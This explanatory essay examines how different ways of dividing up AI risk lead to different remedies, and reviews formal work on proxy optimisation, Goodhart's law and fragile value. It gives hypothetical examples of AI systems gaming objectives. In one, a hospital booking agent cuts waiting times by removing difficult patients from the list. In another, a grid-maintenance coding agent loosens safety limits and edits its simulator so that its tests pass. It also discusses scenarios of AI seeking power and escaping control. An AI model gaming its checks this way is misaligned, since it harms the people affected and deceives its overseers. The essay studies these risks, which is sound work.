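# Ways of dividing up AI risk and the remedies each one implies

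## How dividing up AI risk selects remedies

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. These harms range from unfair decisions about individuals to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to reduce the risk. Their proposals differ partly because they disagree about how AI works, and partly because they divide the problem differently. A decomposition is a division of AI risk into parts, which may be separate routes to harm or factors that must all be present for harm to occur. A solution family is a group of remedies that act on the same part. People who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often use different decompositions, and the one they use largely determines which solution families they consider.

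Developers produce most of a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than by writing it out by hand. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the system scores well on examples or tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, sending messages or changing records, instead of only answering a question. The true objective is what the people concerned want from a system, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that developers train or tell the system to pursue, and misspecification is any difference between the two. Alignment is making an AI system pursue what the people concerned want. This definition is incomplete until someone says whose wishes count, since a user, a company, a government and the public may want different things from the same system. Misuse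 is harm that a person intentionally causes using AI.

### Six diagnoses of one failure

Suppose a health ministry puts an AI agent in charge of hospital bookings and tells it to cut waiting times. A year later, the average wait is down by a third. Part of the improvement is real, but the rest comes from the agent removing difficult patients from the list: those who have several illnesses, need an interpreter or once missed an appointment. An inquiry could reach at least six different verdicts.

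- The ministry chose a bad measure and the agent pushed hard on it, a failure that researchers can model formally, so the ministry should choose a better measure or limit how hard the agent can push.
- The agent learned a wrong goal in training, perhaps "keep the list short" where its developers meant "treat people soon", so the developers should change the training and check what the agent learned.
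- AI gave the ministry too much power over who receives care, so lawmakers should divide that power and let someone outside the ministry check its use.
- The country has no agreement on what fair priority would be, so no instruction could have been right, and people need a way to work the question out before the software fixes an answer by default.
- Patients and doctors had no way to overrule the agent, so they need a right of appeal and the practical means to use it.
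- Nobody could explain why the agent removed one patient and kept another, so hospitals should hold off until researchers can explain such decisions.

All six diagnoses could be true of the same hospital, but their remedies address different problems. A better measure does not reduce the ministry's power, and a more obedient agent would be more useful to a minister who wanted certain patients gone. A right of appeal helps only the patients who know they are off the list. Fully explaining every removal does not settle whether a child should come before a pensioner. If the inquiry has money for only one or two remedies, its choice of diagnosis largely determines the policy.

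### Chains, where one blocked step is enough

How much a remedy can achieve also depends on how the parts of the risk combine to cause harm. In a chain, harm requires every step, so reliably blocking any one step prevents the harm.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses such a chain to estimate how likely AI systems are to escape human control and take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split that event into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their answers with his.

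| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
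| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith called his figures unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He set aside the question of what anyone should do, but most of the rows can easily be matched with a remedy. A ban on building such systems acts on the first. Cheap tools that do the same jobs without long-range planning would weaken the incentives in the second. Technical alignment research belongs to the third row, testing and deployment rules to the fourth, and the ability to detect and shut down a misbehaving system to the fifth. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the total,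 so the best step to work on is the one people can weaken most easily, even if it is less technically interesting than the others.

The superforecasters' estimates support different priorities. They thought alignment would probably be hard, harder than Carlsmith did, but they put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5% where he had 40%. They were more optimistic because they expected people to limit the damage and correct failures in time. Anyone who accepts their estimates should worry a good deal about losing whatever makes such correction possible. Carlsmith did not move his own estimates far towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away, and he considered the last premise substantially a philosophical question rather than a forecasting one.

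The superforecasters also gave all six premises together a probability of 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Carlsmith had warned of biases that could produce a gap like this. People find it difficult to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. He added that the product is a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He defends the method on the grounds that a forecast with few steps, or none, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

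*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways one of these premises could turn out false, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

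Cappelen and colleagues argue that each survival story implies a different strategy. If a scientific barrier exists, safety researchers can turn to lesser harms such as misinformation. People who place their hope in oversight have reason to fund monitoring and ways to disable a system. People who place it in alignment have reason to support technical work on AI goals and, less obviously, to treat AI systems as partners and extend them rights, so that the systems have less cause for conflict. Hope in a ban conflicts with most safety research, because one of the more plausible ways to get a ban is a serious accident, which most safety research tries to prevent. In their illustration, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody halts AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys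 humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should let a given accident happen, since preventing it avoids real harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But they think people who put their hopes in a ban should work on turning accidents and near misses into support for one. Such people may also have reason to prefer liability after the fact to licences before release. So besides different diagnoses having different remedies, a remedy for one part of the problem can make another remedy less likely to succeed.

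The chain form can also mislead people about which remedy to fund. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalises this argument: human frailty is a necessary condition of existential risk from AI, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk; there are good reasons to reduce them anyway; therefore society has little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover. The opening steps hold for a chain, but the final one needs much more support, as the paper itself indicates, because every other link is a necessary condition too. An alignment researcher could replace "human frailty" with "misaligned AI", note that companies want well-behaved products anyway, and conclude that nobody needs to work on frailty. A link's necessity makes it a candidate for a remedy but does not show that the remedy would work or be affordable.

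Combining partial remedies reduces risk less when their failures overlap. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. If the same weakness defeats both, they fail together one time in ten, and the second safeguard adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail, to see how far the failures overlap.

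### Lists, where every route needs its own remedy

The alignment researcher Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called that number "much too low". He worried partly that a chain of conditions makes catastrophe look like a long run of bad luck, when it might be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong.

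Sotala's chapter on catastrophic AI risk describes many ways a catastrophe could come about. An AI system might gain anything from a modest to an overwhelming advantage, become dangerous by any of several paths, acquire autonomy in any of several ways, and be alone or one of many. Some of the dangerous capabilities could appear well before superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task). A remedy aimed only at superintelligence would then come too late for those capabilities.

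*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a much tidier list, covering events in which AI is involved and all or almost all humans die. Its five categories are events that nobody intended and events intended by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Any such event falls into at least one category, so survival requires people to prevent all five. In the paper's story of an unintentional event, robots gradually become the main producers, consumers and voters, farming turns out to be less profitable than solar panels for machines, and most remaining people starve. A perfect safeguard against AI systems that set out to kill everyone would not prevent this outcome. Critch and Tsimerman propose no solutions because, they say, most of the available ones involve decisions about liberty, security and the distribution of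 power, which they wanted to keep out of the article.

Working lists get longer and messier. An informal one that alignment researchers kept on a public forum had 35 entries by August 2021. It includes too little time for safety work, poor coordination between countries, wrongly learned goals, errors in moral philosophy built into an AI system's design, the corruption of human values, extortion between AI systems, narrow AI that makes weapons of mass destruction cheap, and persuasion tools that ruin people's ability to reason together. The person who compiled it hoped that avoiding every entry would mostly eliminate existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. No single family of solutions covers more than a fraction of the list.

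An example with invented numbers shows how much the form matters. If harm requires a chain of six steps, each with a 60% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of harm is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Cutting one step's chance to 30% halves the total to 2.3%, and blocking the step completely reduces the total to zero. If harm can instead come by any of five independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Closing one route reduces that to 18.5%, and three of the five would have to be closed to bring the total below half its original level.

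This reasoning depends heavily on the routes being independent. The entries in the 35-entry list are not really separate routes, as its compiler acknowledged, because some cause others. A race between AI developers, for example, leaves too little time for safety work and contributes to several other entries. Where routes share a cause, a remedy for that cause weakens all of them, and the arithmetic becomes more like that of a chain. It is therefore worth checking whether a list's entries share a cause before concluding that each needs its own programme.

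Some accounts fit neither form. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an overt takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI gradually adds vulnerabilities and weakens economic and political structures, until society is so fragile that a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Such a process may have no single step to block. Preventing one of the smaller harms keeps society somewhat further from collapse, as does anything that strengthens institutions, whether or not it involves AI.

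### Six problems that share a name

Anyone trying to compare remedies soon runs into a problem of vocabulary. At least six different tasks go by the name "the alignment problem":

1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue goals of their own;
2. making the way an AI system processes information intelligible to people;
3. making AI systems good at the tasks that users or designers specify;
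4. making sure AI strengthens human agency, people's continuing ability to form their own aims and affect what happens to them;
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a mathematical ranking of outcomes by how much people want them;
6. making sure AI systems lead to good outcomes for society over the long term.

These tests overlap with the hospital verdicts, and here too an agent can pass one and fail another. For example, an agent that does exactly what the ministry specified passes the third test but may fail the fourth and sixth.

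Confusion starts when someone treats one task as the whole problem. A machine-learning researcher reports that a model now follows instructions more reliably, and calls this progress on alignment. A researcher who fears a takeover replies that it is ordinary product development labelled as safety. They could usefully argue about whether reliability at specified tasks makes a takeover less likely, but neither has stated a view on that, because they use the word "alignment" for different tasks and so miss the question. Putting any of the six tasks at the centre implies a theory of how the other five depend on it, and people cannot defend such a theory very well while it is left implicit in a definition.

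One influential approach, which took shape in the late 2010s at a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, reduced AI risk largely to the problem of learning human values. Its critics say it divides advanced AI agents into those that have a human utility function and those that want to take over, so that solving value learning would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future. They object, first, that it assumes engineers can solve the technical problem for any values and leave the choice of values to politics, when some values may be much easier to instil than others with a given training method. Second, they argue that learning people's values may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people are considerate to friends without knowing their life plans, and an agent could understand exactly what people value and not care. Third, they say the approach ignores the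 setting in which AI is built and used. Market pressure, bureaucracy and political conflict will shape the systems that companies build, and a controllable AI system may only speed up the damage a badly run institution does.

At least one reader objected that the critics had attacked a caricature of the Berkeley position. Another defended the broad label by comparing it to "ethics", which is a useful word even though it covers everything from the meaning of moral terms to rules for organ donation. That defense seems fair up to a point. A broad name for a field does little harm if people say which task they mean when they claim progress or ask for money.

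### Evidence that framing and remedy go together

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) has the most direct data on whether researchers' remedies follow their view of the problem in practice. It compares AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and the harms of systems already in use, with AI safety, which has concentrated on risks that grow with AI's capabilities. It covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh developed categories of risk and of mitigation by hand, and one of them then assigned each paper up to three.

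Some remedies appear entirely or almost entirely in one field. Safety papers almost never cover methods for involving affected people in system design, or work on institutional transparency. Only safety papers use circuit analysis, which traces how the internal parts of a model produce its output, or monitor a model's written reasoning for problems. The two fields also propose different remedies for risks they both recognize. Both describe AI governance as inadequate, but ethics papers mostly propose governance that establishes liability and accountability, while safety papers propose governance that makes systems technically robust. Both discuss models that anyone can download, but safety papers treat them chiefly as a misuse problem.

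The fields overlap, especially in methods for finding out what people value and training systems to respect it, but they seldom discuss this overlap with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, leaving 163 that engaged more. Those 163 raised discrimination as a risk more often than the disengaged papers did (42 to 50%, depending on the group, against 35%), but worked less often on methods for making systems fair (18 to 25% against 30%). These differences were not individually statistically significant, but they suggest that researchers can take up another field's concern about a risk without adopting its remedies.

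The study drew its two collections from different places by design, so the selection itself accounts for some of the contrast between them. One person assigned the risks and remedies from titles and abstracts, with no independent check. The authors checked the model's engagement scores on 272 papers, but agreement was modest until they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. The data also cannot show whether researchers' diagnoses lead to their remedies or the other way around. A researcher trained in law, for example, may see a problem of accountability because accountability is what lawyers know how to provide.

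*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons people give for being worried or unworried about AI, a step that comes before choosing remedies. The study used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and March 2026, a series of long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. Three language models working together extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looked for where the arguments conflicted.

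On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the underlying disagreements but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements but only 11% of the premises. Disputes about current facts were about half as common as the number of factual premises would predict, and value judgements were also under-represented. The pattern was similar for jobs, where forecasts made up an even larger share of the disagreements. On AI companions, optimists and pessimists seemed to differ instead over what counts as a genuine relationship and how much it matters, but that topic had so few conclusions that this difference from the other topics could be due to chance.

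The study draws on a single podcast, whose guests may be unusually fond of scientific argument. The method also relies on language models to fill in what speakers left unsaid, which matters most for values, since speakers left 43% of their value judgements implicit. Two human reviewers who checked 200 extracted arguments had no reservations about 196 of them. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts debated for months, and which likewise traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models. The finding is probably sound for the kind of expert who goes on such programmes, but it is weaker evidence about the wider public. The researchers also did not ask speakers what they would do about the risk.

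A remedy has to act on a cause, so how people divide up AI risk affects which remedies make sense. Koçak and colleagues compare the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants that filter out manipulation much as email software filters spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Defensive tools and quick repairs are worth funding if LeCun is right about the mechanism, but if Yampolskiy is right, repairs made after the failure would come too late.

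## Strong optimisation of a wrong goal

One verdict on the hospital agent was that the ministry chose a bad measure and the agent pushed hard on it. The most mathematical account of catastrophic AI risk gives the same explanation on a larger scale. It locates the danger in the AI system, in the combination of a misspecified objective and optimising power, which is how strongly a system can push the world towards outcomes that score well on its objective. Catastrophe requires both, because a booking agent that can only suggest appointment times does little damage with a bad measure, and a very powerful agent with exactly the right objective would, on this account, do what people want.

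### Fragile value and Goodhart's law

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morality in detail. He imagined a mind with every human value except boredom, which finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He thought there was more than one value whose omission would do this much damage, but he did not think this was true of every value.

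Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily see endless repetition as pointless, because the human appetite for novelty is a product of evolution that other minds need not share. He expected most systems that maximise something to explore until they had a good option and then repeat it, and nothing in their goals would count the repetition as a mistake. He denied that he was merely defending human tastes. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he thought it would come about only if whatever shapes the future values such a galaxy. The essay mostly states this position without proving it, since Yudkowsky left most of the defence to his earlier writing.

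Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. At first this helps its research. But its members have limited time, so to keep raising the count they stop caring whether papers are original or significant and publish many variations on the same one, which makes the research worse.

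Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system similarly scores well on its proxy objective in a way that defeats the purpose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) acknowledges that most recorded cases have been harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. Goodhart's law alone therefore gives reason to expect disappointing results. An argument for catastrophe must also show that strong optimisation can sacrifice nearly everything people care about. Several researchers have tried to prove under what conditions it would do so.

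### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
- The robot's proxy utility rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the others.
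- Resources are limited. Every attribute costs something, and once the budget is spent, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy utility is as high as the budget allows, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting its own score, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The robot needs no hostility towards the unmentioned attributes to do this, because they use resources that could raise its score.

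Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have finite attention, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. Suppose the system starts at 3 for revenue and engagement and 6.4 for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8, and the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system raises those two together, utility first climbs to 20. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero and utility has fallen to 14.1. Anyone who watched only the first phase would conclude that the proxy worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that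 utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two quantities they put in the proxy.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main one is compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness. If it holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will end below that level if an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. This is true however the robot optimises.

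Neth raises two objections to this second theorem. First, compactness does not settle whether optimising a proxy does harm, which can also depend on how far each good starts above its floor. Take a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2), because beauty can then fall by only 2. Compactness holds in both cases. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, but proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

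Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states as better or worse, and it is plausible for many attributes. No amount of anything else would make up for losing breathable air, for example. The repaired argument establishes a loss relative to the present, not an unlimited one. Neth also points out that the result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm arrives. The argument also covers only proxies that leave something out, but designers can include everything and still get some of it wrong.

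### A proxy that is wrong in a few places

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study errors of that kind. They imagine researchers who train an agent, make sure its values are close enough to human values, and then deploy it. In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of possible states, and human values and the agent's values each give every state a score from 0 to 1. The researchers can guarantee that the two sets of scores differ on at most a fraction β of the states, where β is called the disagreement rate.

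Once deployed, the agent acts on the world with optimising power k. At k = 0, it leaves the probability of every state unchanged. As k grows, the expected score by the agent's own values never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on the states the agent scores highest. The agent's values are catastrophic if expected human value tends to its lowest possible level as k grows, for any starting probabilities and any method of optimisation. The Boltzmann optimiser is one such method. It multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × the agent's score), then rescales the results to add up to one.

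In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People score the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent has the first three scores right but gives the crash a 1. It is wrong about one state in four, so β is 0.25.

Suppose all four outcomes start out equally likely. At k = 1 the multipliers are e^0.9, e^0.7, e^0.4 and e^1, or about 2.46, 2.01, 1.49 and 2.72, which add up to 8.68. The chance of a crash is 2.72/8.68, or 31%. Expected human value is (0.9 × 2.46 + 0.7 × 2.01 + 0.4 × 1.49 + 0 × 2.72)/8.68, or 0.49. The same calculation for other values of k gives these results:

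| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had all four scores right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | under 0.0001 | 0.90 |

A weak agent with the wrong score does almost no harm, but also no good. Giving it more power makes it disastrous, even though the same increase would make an agent with the correct score nearly ideal. A test that sampled only the other three combinations of power and score would not reveal the problem.

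The junction illustrates a general theorem. If people consider no state perfect and do not score all states the same, catastrophic values can pass the test whenever it allows a wrong score for even one state. One example is the human scores with the worst state's score changed to 1. Every other state scores less than 1, so the probability concentrates on the worst one. A yard with 20 two-way switches has more than a million configurations, and the researchers would have to score every one correctly.

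The outlook is better if some states are perfect, because the agent's values are then fully catastrophic only if they are wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If a tenth of all states are perfect and people give at least three different scores, a disagreement rate of 10% or less rules out fully catastrophic values. But this protection is limited. If people gave a 1 to both trains going straight on, and the agent agreed but also gave the crash a 1, the Boltzmann optimiser would end up at each outcome half the time. Those values are not catastrophic under the definition, but nobody would accept them in a signalling system.

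Cross and colleagues then consider a continuous world, in which states vary smoothly and small disagreements are acceptable. They guarantee that the chance of the two scores differing by more than α is less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic values still meet the guarantee. The proof takes the human scores and adds a very thin spike at the worst state, reaching up to 1. The spike covers too little of the world to break the guarantee, but an agent with enough optimising power ends up on it.

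### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true objective a designer would have to supply. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. These are attractive because a developer can reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. In their model, the designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the course of action that scores highest.

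Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best expected result from behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result from skilfully maximising an objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random score of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition to produce high-scoring images. In the settings they have in mind, the second result is much worse than the first because the agent pursues the wrong goal competently. They count any result below a threshold between the two as a catastrophe.

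A simplified case shows why safety takes so much information. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, independently of the others, and the agent can reach only one outcome in 1,000. This is like sorting all the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be reachable. The agent will pick the top-scoring outcome in that group. The designer does not know which group it will be, so they have to make the top-scoring outcomes safe across all 1,000. Raising the chance that a group's top outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information, so the whole objective needs at least 2,300 bits.

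The general theorem has the same form:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ W)

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. V is the safety threshold. W is the average result of maximising an uninformative objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are: D(V ‖ W) = V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W)). D grows as W approaches zero, that is, as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is roughly how many safe outcomes the designer must list for at least one to turn out to be possible.

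Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective penalises outages and rewards passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many others to forbid in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes of data, and that a safe objective would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

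That estimate is open to question. D reflects the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, an even chance of safety takes about four bits. Even if the agent could reach only one outcome in a billion, the bound would be four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which any AI developer could supply. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. They may be, since a superintelligence could presumably bring about a huge variety of worlds, most of which might be uninhabitable, but their rarity is an input to the theorem, which does not establish it.

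The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is untrue of people and of trained AI systems. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, so that the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters. They argue that the bound stays high, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable. A cluster as broad as "the grid runs much as it did last year" would almost certainly contain something the agent could achieve, and the bound would then shrink to a few bits. The argument that people would have to specify an impossible amount therefore depends on how broadly AI systems generalise from what people tell them, which the theorem does not establish. Marklund and colleagues add that developers often stop training a system before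 they deploy it, so the system is not explicitly maximising an objective when people use it.

### From possible disasters to likely ones

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They describe the spike in their continuous world as "not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test most natural proxies would be well aligned. Estimating the chance of disaster would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. There is some evidence that training tends to produce simple functions, and human values with one spike at the worst possible state do not look simple. But Cross and colleagues point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a general tendency towards simplicity does not settle how likely such a proxy is.

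The theorems also concern what happens as optimising power grows without limit, and a rare error may matter only when that power is very high. Take a world of a million equally likely states. People and the agent both score half of them 0.9 and the rest 0.4, except for one disaster, which people score 0 and the agent scores 1. With the Boltzmann formula, the chance of disaster is 0.03% at k = 50, 4% at k = 100, 87% at k = 150 and 99.9% at k = 200. At the junction, where one state in four was wrong, the chance had already reached 70% at k = 10. Reducing the number of errors therefore does make the agent safer, up to some level of power. But at k = 50 expected human value is 0.90, as good as this world allows, so nobody could tell from the agent's record what would happen at k = 150.

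Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a reason to expect harm even if nobody constructs a spike. They treat a system's score on the proxy as its true value plus an error, so keeping only the highest-scoring systems selects partly for value and partly for error. Drawing on theorems by other mathematicians, they argue that the result depends mainly on which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning which more often takes extreme values. If extreme value is more common than extreme error, the highest scores mostly reflect value and further optimisation helps. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the value's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

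Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a better argument about likelihood than the existence proofs provide, since it relies on a general property of errors, but it is still far from a proof. The underlying theorems cover particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can measure how heavy the relevant tails are, because that would require the true objective in mathematical form, and this uncertainty is not evidence that the tails are heavy.

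Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, try to close the gap with an argument about training instead. They expect that AI systems capable of novel science will have to be goal-directed, meaning that the best way to predict what they do in new situations is to ask what would achieve some goal. They think training that only rewards or corrects behaviour is too imprecise to determine which goal a system acquires, so they would expect misaligned systems even if developers knew exactly what to ask for. If they are right, the theorems describe systems that developers are likely to build, but experiments are needed to show whether real systems pursue any goal so consistently.

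### Whether a near miss is a catastrophe

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether small errors in an AI system's values would matter much. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. One person might also reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and a future shaped by an AI system with values inside that range would, on average, be no worse for anyone than one shaped by some other person. The range may be small, but proving perfect alignment impossible is still not enough to prove doom. One also has to show that AI systems' values will differ too much from human values, and nobody knows how large a difference would be too large.

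Grace thinks the values of AI systems may not differ much from human values, because the systems learn from examples. Yudkowsky's thought experiments remove a component of value, such as boredom. Grace observes that human faces are fragile by the same reasoning, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Omitting boredom is the sort of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, and it may be a poor guide to the mistakes of a system trained on a lot of data. Grace also asks for a concrete description of values that would be disastrous if carried out, yet are close enough to human values that a well-trained system might have them.

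One reply is that generating a typical face is a much easier test than strong optimisation. A face generator produces examples like those it was trained on, whereas a strong optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the training data. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that image-recognition networks would score highly, and found some that the networks classified with great confidence but that meant nothing to people. Marklund and colleagues list this result among harmless examples of reward hacking. A system can thus model ordinary faces very well and still be badly wrong about which possible image is the most face-like. This seems to me the weak point of the analogy, though it counts against Grace's argument only if future AI systems search that widely.

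Cross and colleagues give another reply. In their model, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about and is wrong only about how they trade off. Suppose people value 2a + b, the agent values a + 2b, and the two attributes can add up to at most 1. The agent produces only b, so people get 1 when they could have had 2 by producing only a. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that such an agent can reduce human value to a given level or lower exactly when some state on the frontier is that bad for people. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

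This shows that listing everything people care about is not enough, but it does not quite answer Grace, because the theorem allows the agent to have any trade-offs, including ones no person would recognise. If people valued 1.1a + b in the same example and the agent valued a + 1.1b, people would lose only 9% of the best possible result. The loss also depends on the shape of the frontier. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1 instead, the agent that values a + 2b still gives people who value 2a + b 80% of their best possible result.

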